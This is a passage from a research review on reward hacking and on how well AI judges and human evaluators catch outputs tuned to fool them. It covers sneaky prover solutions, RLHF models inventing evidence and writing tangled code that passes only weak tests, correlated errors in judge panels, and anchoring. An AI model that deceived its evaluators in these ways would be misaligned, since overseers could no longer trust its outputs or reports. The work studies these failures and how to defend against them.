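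Both models then went back to their starting weights for the next round. Only the verifier's training examples changed, so each new verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled the previous ones.

The verifiers became harder to fool. With a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the team's three attacks worked until round 4, but they generally needed more training steps in later rounds. With a verifier ten times larger, none worked after round 0.

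The wrong solutions also became subtler. One from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from round 3 correctly adds the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875. This makes the number of gallons to buy one too high, but the rest of the solution follows correctly from that error. Not every late solution was this subtle, and another from round 3 treats November as having 11 days.

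In a pilot study, 10 contractors had one minute to judge each solution. They caught most of the sneaky solutions at first, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues plot this decline without giving percentages, and they call the pilot potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so the main alternative explanation is that fatigue may have lowered their accuracy, since practice would have raised it.

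The same pilot included solutions from a simpler scheme with no roles, which rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score. The contractors' accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This is weak evidence against fatigue, but also a reason to be cautious about the main result, because the simpler scheme is closer to how developers normally tune a model.

The pilot also compares later rounds with earlier ones rather than tuned solutions with untuned ones. At most, it suggests that errors that fool a more robust verifier are harder for people to catch. Wang's experiments with model judges suggested something similar.

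The main human study was larger, with 75 contractors, a 45-second limit and 15,983 judgments, but it covered the helpful solutions instead of the sneaky ones. Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. They became slower and less accurate when the team trained a prover only to get right answers, because its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. So text can become harder for people to judge even when the training has no evaluator to exploit.

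Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of OpenAI's prover at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They propose using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The rewritten solutions were almost as accurate as the originals (56.9% against 57.0%), but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

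### Tuning on a reward model that never saw the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's false-positive rates directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training against a reward model.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The team tuned it separately against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

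In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests the benchmark had for each problem. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. The source evaluator in this task was therefore a pair of tests that imitated a hurried person's checking, rather than a model judge.

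For the reading task, the team hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. No participant knew whether an output came from the tuned or the untuned model. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs. The last column uses Wang's measure, which divides the rise in that rate by the largest rise possible.

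| Source evaluator | Before tuning | After tuning | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this reading task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 41% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 29.6% | 47.9% | 26% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Zhou's four second judges ranged from 17% to 65% on the same measure, so people were about as vulnerable as other models, although the tasks were very different. The reading task has no transfer ratio because the reward models scored answers instead of accepting or rejecting them.

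Wen and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned models only on questions that both got wrong. Each reading question had only one wrong answer, so both models argued for the same false conclusion, and people found the tuned model's argument more convincing. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the tuned model's outputs, so the rise in errors did not come from a few gullible people.

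The tuned reading model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for its answer, while the untuned model sometimes defended one answer and then the other. Programs from the tuned coding model were more tangled, which made people rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the team rewarded correctness instead, people's false-positive rates rose much less.

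But the reading task was very hard for the evaluators even before the tuning. They had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about 15 minutes to read. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time. They must have relied heavily on the argument itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report two serious problems with the reading task:

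- The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
- The model being tuned saw only the first 482 tokens or so of each story. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

A model in this position can't learn to find the right answer, so it can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the tuned model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

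They then fixed the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement.

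They found milder faults in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat that training run, so the programming result is harder to dismiss.

Wen's team disputed that the missing text was a mistake. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier debate experiments had not been given it either. The team argued that real raters have no time to check every answer against a long article, and that many developers have to shorten inputs because they lack the computing power of the largest companies. The team still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that where to draw the line was debatable.

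The first argument is partly convincing, since a reward model that isn't given the story imitates reasonably well a rater who doesn't read it. But the argument doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The judges in the debate experiments also had help that this reward model lacked, such as verified quotations. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the paper doesn't explain why.

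### Two claims that the critique affects differently

The critique seriously weakens the original paper's broader claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Developers try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way of answering, and when the critics gave the model a way to answer, it learned to answer correctly.

A narrower claim is that text tuned on an evaluator without access to the facts can also mislead people who have access. People read the tuned arguments with the passage beside them and accepted more wrong answers than before, and the faults in the training don't change that. If anything, the missing passage makes the result more striking, because the readers had information that the source evaluator lacked and still made the same errors.

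Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They reason that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, so a run without exploitation should not mislead them. This is plausible, but they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises, which excludes a model that becomes more accurate overall but also more convincing when it is wrong. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether people accept those answers more readily than the untuned model's errors.

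Evaluators outside this experiment often lack the facts too, as when someone rates advice before they can know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) compares a model trained on immediate feedback to advise people in a marketplace with one trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. In a study with real people, those advised by the first model ended up worse off and had more regrets. Once they learned the outcome, they also rated its help lower. The same person can therefore accept an exploit at first and reject it after seeing the result.

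### Persuasive advisers with verified quotations

Other people judged arguments about similar stories much more successfully. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a reader who hadn't seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. People who hadn't read the story then chose between a right and a wrong answer. They read either arguments from a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, or a debate between two models that defended opposite answers.

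| Reader | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With a single adviser, selecting more persuasive arguments made GPT-4-Turbo a less accurate judge, because advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones. In debates, more persuasive models made GPT-4-Turbo more accurate. This also held for model judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments. But Khan and colleagues measured these trends only with model judges. The human figures in the table come from best-of-16 arguments, with no untuned arguments for comparison, so they don't show whether the selection made people easier to mislead.

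People with a single adviser were 78% accurate. Since right and wrong advisers were equally common, they accepted at most 44% of the wrong answers. In Wen's experiment, people accepted 65–70% of the tuned model's wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but two differences in the conditions probably mattered.

One difference is that Khan and colleagues used a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only verified ones. Invented quotations, which helped Wen's model persuade people, would have been much less useful in this setup. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

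The other difference is the time per judgment. Khan's judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each, reading transcripts of at most 900 words. Wen's evaluators had a third of that time for a passage several times longer.

### Essays that pleased only the model

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model judge's approval did not carry over to people. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each. Before each revision, GPT-3.5 also judged the essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggesting improvements. The model's weights never changed, so all the optimization took place within one conversation.

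Three people from a pool of 23 annotators, who had humanities degrees or taught humanities, graded each essay against the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay. The judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the annotators' scores rose steadily.

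The exploit failed on a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 as well as on human readers, so this result doesn't show that people are harder to fool than models. The fresh copy scored one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. The exploit therefore depended on the history that the author and judge shared, and it failed on evaluators that lacked it.

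The gap was smaller when GPT-4 was used in both roles, and in that experiment the human scores rose in the later drafts. Pan and colleagues used the human grades as the measure of true quality, so their design could not distinguish an essay that fooled both the judge and the graders from a real improvement.

Similarly, the tuned answers in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment got higher scores from other model judges but not from human experts. The exploit was probably a matter of layout.

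### Why some exploits reach people

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people could check | Time for each judgment | Did the tuned text fool people more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky solutions | The whole solution | 1 minute | Apparently, in later rounds |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | A passage too long to read in full | 3 minutes | Yes |
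| Wen and colleagues, programming | The program, using their own tests | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, single adviser | Verified quotations only | Over 9 minutes on average | No untuned comparison |
| Pan and colleagues | The whole essay | No stated limit | No |

None of these studies varied only the time or only the readers' expertise, so it is hard to say how much each matters. The effect of expertise is especially uncertain because Wen's evaluators also had relevant skills, and experienced programmers still accepted nearly half of the tuned model's wrong programs.

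Access to the facts seems to help only when people have time to use them and their check differs from the one the tuning exploited. The programmers could run the code, which should have exposed many of the errors, but they tended to write a few simple tests, the kind that training had rewarded programs for passing. The benchmark's full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, showed that the programs were wrong.

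Whether an exploit also works on people depends partly on its type. Layout and a shared conversation raised models' scores without impressing people, while invented evidence and well-hidden errors worked on both. Studies of persuasion support the second finding, although their models were not tuned against a judge. In the first large experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. It was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade, and it lowered people's accuracy when it argued for wrong answers. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, so a reader who sees many outputs from one model may become harder to fool.

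Much of this persuasion involves claims that a reader could check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations and found that persuaders used misleading but technically true statements, with no outright false ones, in only 1.4% of them. In one of its analyses, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success. Looking up the facts would expose false statements but would not make flattery less appealing.

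Transfer to people may also depend on where the source evaluator got its standards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model that learns from people's comparisons can pick up their preference for agreement, which further training then amplifies. People are likely to fall for the exploit because the reward model learned the weakness from them. Both reward models in Wen's reading task had learned from human verdicts, so they may have passed on a weakness for confident, well-evidenced arguments in the same way.

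However, an evaluator doesn't have to imitate people to share their errors. OpenAI's verifiers learned from known answers rather than human ratings, but the sneaky solutions from late in training still seem to have been harder for people to catch.

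## How many independent opinions a panel of judges gives

A developer who distrusts any single judge can have several judges vote. The panel stops an exploit only if enough judges reject it, so its value depends on how often they make the same mistake about the same output. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, probably in part because they were trained on much of the same text.

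### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time.

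The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still cast correlated votes, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors in separate rooms will all tend to believe the lie. Considering only trials with a convincing liar could restore independence, but it would violate the theorem's other premise, competence, because each juror in those trials is more likely to be wrong than right. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that voters are competent more often than not. Under that version, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, set by how often the evidence is misleading.

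Tuning a model against a judge amounts to searching for cases that mislead the judge. If each judge is more likely to accept a tuned wrong answer than reject it, adding independent judges makes the panel's majority vote worse. For example, if nine independent judges each have a 30% chance of rejecting the answer, the majority will reject it only 10% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

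A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling measures how much correlation reduces a panel's value:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula compares averages. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of k such errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two equal. It is k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1, and however many judges join, it can't exceed 1/φ. In the additive model, φ is the shared part of the error variance, Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(U)). A panel whose members share half their error variance can therefore never be worth more than two votes.

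Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges classified pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one followed from the other. There were three sets of 1,000 questions, and 100 people had already answered each question. Kohli took the most common human answer as correct, recorded which questions each judge got wrong, and correlated these errors for all 36 pairs of judges. On the main set, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391:

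9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges would give the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would give 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

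The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with a simulation in which judges of the same ability make errors independently. In RewardBench, the fourth set, judges pick the better of two responses.

| Questions | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
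| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and it did worse on three datasets. But a developer can't tell which judge is best without checking the judges' answers against an answer key. On MNLI, the panel's vote scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score of a judge picked at random.

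Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers. On the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting can't correct a mistake that all the judges make. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the other three scores unchanged. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered the MNLI score to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one. Choosing weights to cancel correlated errors closed a fifth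 of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

### Human panels and larger panels

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each question from the 100 that people had given, treating the people as interchangeable. Part of the difference from the models arises because the model panel has only nine voters. With the same correlations, nine people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes.

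A bigger problem is that the same 100 labels also decided which answer was correct. If most people make the same mistake, the mistake counts as correct. The human figures therefore leave out the errors that people share most widely, such as believing a confident falsehood, so they are weak evidence that other human raters would catch an exploit that fools one of them.

A panel can have a high count and still judge poorly. Nine judges who guessed at random would have uncorrelated errors, and so nine effective votes. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the count on MNLI fell to 1.93.

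The count also depends on what one measures. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 judges on the same three kinds of question. By Kohli's measure, the panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The paper also compared the spread of the judges' votes with the spread of people's labels. The panel matched the human spread about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. Its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 human labels, though varied errors help little if they don't cancel out when averaged.

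Choosing judges by how well they perform as a group can improve a panel slightly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them. The best swaps made the errors 25 to 56% more varied by their measure and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, but their votes largely duplicated those of other members. Li and colleagues found these swaps using the correct answers to the same questions on which they measured the gains, so a developer without an answer key could not repeat the search.

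Repeated votes from one model can be worth about as much as votes from nine models. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the winners of A/B tests, and 16 votes from one model were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Replacing half of them with votes from another model or a different prompt made no clear difference.

Newer judges still share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models released by autumn 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine sets of human-graded material. The judges' median verdict was never significantly better than the verdict of the most accurate judge. The paper also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. On the sets with graded scales, language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected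 if their errors were independent of Jev's.

All of these figures describe judges' errors on material that nobody had tuned to mislead them. In Kohli's three main tests, the judges weren't scoring a model's output. Agreement on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of whether outputs tuned to fool one judge also fool others, so the correlation of 0.391 could be much higher or lower on tuned outputs.

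### A panel facing tuned answers

Zhou tested a panel of three judges, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on maths answers from a Qwen3-4B model trained to write answers that it would itself approve. The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted in the most conservative of the three training runs. The bottom row is the product of the judges' separate rates, which is the share a panel would accept if the judges' errors were independent.

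| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, the strictest member | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| All three judges | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, if independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

After tuning, the panel passed 55% of wrong answers. It would still have passed 47% if the judges had erred independently, so most of the failure came from each judge being easy to fool on its own. Qwen3-4B and Gemma each accepted over 90% of the wrong answers, so even independent verdicts from them would have caught few of the errors that got past Llama. Correlation between the judges' errors accounts for the other 8 points. Before tuning, it accounted for 20 of the 44 points, and its share fell as the judges' individual false-positive rates rose.

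A majority vote would have accepted more wrong answers than the unanimity rule did. Three independent judges with these rates would accept 92% of wrong answers by majority, slightly more than the most lenient of them would accept alone. But unanimity also rejects right answers. The published figures imply that the panel accepted only 64% of them after tuning, so its approval barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

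The result was similar when Gemma wrote and judged the answers. In two runs where training exploited Gemma, the share of wrong answers that both Gemma and Qwen3-4B accepted rose from 32% to 54% in one run and 61% in the other.

Correlation mattered more for computer programs that nobody had tuned. All three judges accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two of the judges were Qwen models, which may have raised the correlation.

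### Why a vote cannot remove an error that every judge rewards

Zhou also gives a mathematical argument that no ordinary voting rule can solve this problem. Let s be a signal that all the judges respond to, such as how plausible a wrong answer looks. The argument has three premises:

- Each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as s rises.
- Once s is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.
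- The voting rule is monotone, meaning that changing a member's verdict from "reject" to "accept" never makes the panel reject an answer it would otherwise have accepted. The panel also accepts any answer that all its members accept.

The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer then also never falls as s rises. It is at least as high as the chance that all the judges accept, so it approaches 100% wherever each judge's chance does. Majority votes, weighted votes with positive weights and unanimity rules are all monotone.

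Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy. Each of three judges accepts 95% of the convincing ones and 15% of the clumsy ones, so each has an overall false-positive rate of 55%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 17% of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 43%, because they all accept 86% of the convincing ones. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel's false-positive rate rises to 86%.

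The premise about a shared signal is the most likely to fail. It holds for a tidy solution with one wrong sum, which many judges accept, but not for every exploit. Wrong answers that one of Wang's models had learned to write for Qwen2.5-1.5B were less likely than ordinary wrong answers to fool Llama-3.2-3B. The feature that made Qwen accept these answers must have made Llama more likely to reject them, so a unanimity rule would have stopped many of them. Even if every judge rewards a signal to some extent, a unanimity rule still works if one member's acceptance rate stays low. A majority rule with three judges would need two such members.

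The assumption of conditional independence matters less. If the verdicts are still positively correlated given s, unanimous errors are more common, so the real panel is worse than the one in the argument. The real panel would be better only if its judges tended to reject what the others accepted.

Non-monotone rules are possible but don't look promising. A panel could treat unanimous approval as suspicious, but it would then reject the best answers too. Using disagreement as a warning doesn't work either, because an error that every judge makes causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that with any number of evaluators, not only two, scores alone cannot separate a shared error from a real difference in quality.

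### Training against the panel

Using a panel as the training reward did not improve accuracy when Zhou tried it with the same three judges, even though the model had to satisfy all of them. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 0.56 to 0.85.

The transfer ratio from the panel to Qwen3-14B is about 0.9, compared with 0.77 when Qwen3-4B was the only source judge. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and Qwen3-14B is related to one of the panel's members, so the difference may not be reliable. But the additive model predicts it. Averaging k judges reduces private error to Var(U)/k and leaves C as it was, so an outside judge shares this fraction of the panel's overstatement:

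Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(U)/k)

In the worked example, half of each judge's error variance is shared with other judges. For the average of three judges, the shared fraction is 0.75. With the best of 16 answers, the panel overstates quality by 0.91, compared with 1.25 for a single judge, and real quality rises by 1.37 instead of 1.25. The outside judge's overstatement still grows slightly, from 0.62 to 0.68, because the larger shared fraction outweighs the drop in the panel's own overstatement.

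### When a panel is enough

A panel reduces errors peculiar to individual members. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, then used every combination of five reward models to pick the best one. The full panel overrated its chosen answers less than single reward models did and picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often. No weighting rule clearly beat a plain average at finding right answers. The average found one for 10% of the problems, while a perfect selector would have found one for 37%. The small model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with a better model.

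Panels have also beaten every one of their members on material that wasn't tuned to fool a judge. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels for 12,726 products. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time, more than any single judge did. Different models helped more than different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The comparison with single judges favours the majority, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label as correct without review whenever the majority matched it, which happened for 89% of products. A person who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%.

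In *SLMJury* (2026), by contrast, the best three-judge panel reached 89.61% accuracy and the best single judge 89.55%. A panel therefore seems most useful when nobody knows which judge is best, or when the members are similarly accurate but make different mistakes.

For tuned outputs, it also matters how hard the optimizer has searched. If the panel's average error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that selecting the best of K answers overstates quality by at most

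√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any constant leniency. Adding judges lowers v only until the shared error is all that remains. In the worked example, even an unlimited panel would lower this bound by just 29%, and going from 16 to 256 samples would cancel the improvement. A panel can be enough for mild selection when a ground-truth check on a sample of the selected outputs shows that few errors get past it.

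## Checks that reach their own answer first

Even if a panel's judges come from different companies, they may all just read an answer and decide whether it looks right, so an error that looks right can get past all of them. A developer can instead keep the same judge but change how it evaluates, for example by having it solve the problem itself and accept only answers that match its own. This works very well for problems with one short answer, provided the judge can solve them.

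### Anchoring on the answer in view

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward something seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

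*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges for the same effect. The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier attempt's supposed score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight gave lower scores with the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by 0.71 points. The note also called the text a revision, so the number may not explain the whole drop. In a classification task from industry, a note suggesting a wrong label changed 10% of correct judgments to that label.

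Thinking for longer doesn't seem to help. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect in the one case where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that no amount of extra deliberation reduced anchoring on numbers.

A judge can be swayed by the answer it is checking. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noticed that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths problems that it could solve. In a small test, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, though it often copied the mistake from the answer it was judging. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in only 3.

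Being able to solve a problem helps a judge less than one might expect. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. They focused on questions that the judge had answered correctly and another model had answered wrongly. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging those wrong answers.

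### Writing down an answer before comparing

Zhou tried several ways of asking Qwen3-4B to judge the wrong answers it had learned to write during self-play.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scored the answer | 90.6% |
| Scored it after an instruction to solve the problem first | 71.9% |
| Wrote down its own answer, then compared the two | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the answer, then compared | 1.0% |

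The middle two rows come from a sample of 128 questions, so the 1.2% probably represents a single answer. In both rows, the judge could always see the answer it was checking. To commit first, it had to write a line beginning "My answer:" before comparing, and the answer it was checking passed only if it matched the judge's own. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate to 3.5%. When the judge solved the question without seeing the answer, it still accepted 97% of right answers, so this didn't make it too strict.

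Zhou concludes that the shown answer had anchored the judge and that committing to its own answer first removed this effect. The output format may also have mattered. The standard prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but it limited the reply to 256 tokens and put the score first and the explanation last. If the version with the extra instruction kept this format, the judge had to give its score before writing out any working.

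Some evidence suggests that this order matters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, spent four rounds rewriting the rubric of a judge of code quality without improving its agreement with reference scores. Asking the judge to explain before scoring then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was only five of the 54 code directories, and a model had supplied most of the reference scores.

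Committing first also meant that the judge no longer made the final decision, because a response passed only if it matched the judge's own answer. Strict comparison is important in its own right. Zhao and colleagues used the word "Solution" to get a judge to accept an empty response, even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

The judge can instead try to prove the answer wrong. *SVSR* (2026), which trains models to check their own reasoning about images and text, reports that models leaned heavily towards confirming an answer when they checked it by solving the problem again. Trying to disprove the answer gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall.

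The check also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play and rewarded only answers that matched the judge's own blind solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. With ordinary scoring as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. The new reward prevented exploitation but barely changed the model's accuracy at maths.

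The exploits that had carried over from Gemma to Qwen3-4B in two runs also stopped working when Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind. The share of Gemma's wrong answers it accepted in those runs fell from 62% and 64% when it scored them to 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved blind. It had eight times as many tokens for the blind solution, so extra room to reason may account for part of the difference. Even so, whether an exploit transfers depends on how the second evaluator works as well as on which model it is.

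### A ceiling on false positives

Suppose a judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the one it is checking, and accepts only an exact match. If the answer it is checking is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. The chance of making that particular mistake can't exceed the chance of making any mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Solve accuracy here is the share of problems the judge solves correctly, counting only those where the answer it is checking is wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these, so it could accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted about 1%, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong and the judge's mistake rarely matched the model's.

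A judge that exceeds this ceiling cannot have reached its answer independently. When instructed to solve the problem first, Qwen3-4B had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, 65 points above the ceiling. Zhou also uses this excess, Δ, to calculate the minimum amount of information that leaked from the shown answer into the judge's own solution. The minimum is 2Δ² nats, or about 1.2 bits here. This interpretation assumes that the judge solved the problem and compared the answers. If it skipped the solving, the excess shows only that it was rating plausibility.

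The test works in only one direction, because an anchored judge can still stay below the ceiling. This is especially likely for a weak judge, since one that solves 30% of the problems has a ceiling of 70%.

Zhou's conditions also made the ceiling unusually low. With its reasoning switched off, the model failed about 80% of the problems, and most of these were easy for a judge that could work through them. A model using its full ability fails mainly on hard problems, and a judge of similar ability will fail many of the same ones. If the judge solves only 60% of the problems the model fails, the ceiling rises to 40%.

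### Judges that cannot solve the problem

Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference to grade against. On MMLU Pro, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions, and they expect the threshold to differ on other tasks. A judge with a wrong reference will also reject right answers, and the false-positive rate does not measure those errors.

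Zhou found a similar threshold when judges chose the best of 16 programs for each problem. When the judge first committed to a solution of its own, the gap between judged and real pass rates grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B but shrank from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B. The smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so they were a poor standard for comparison. The 14B model's gap was 0.225, almost the same as the 8B model's.

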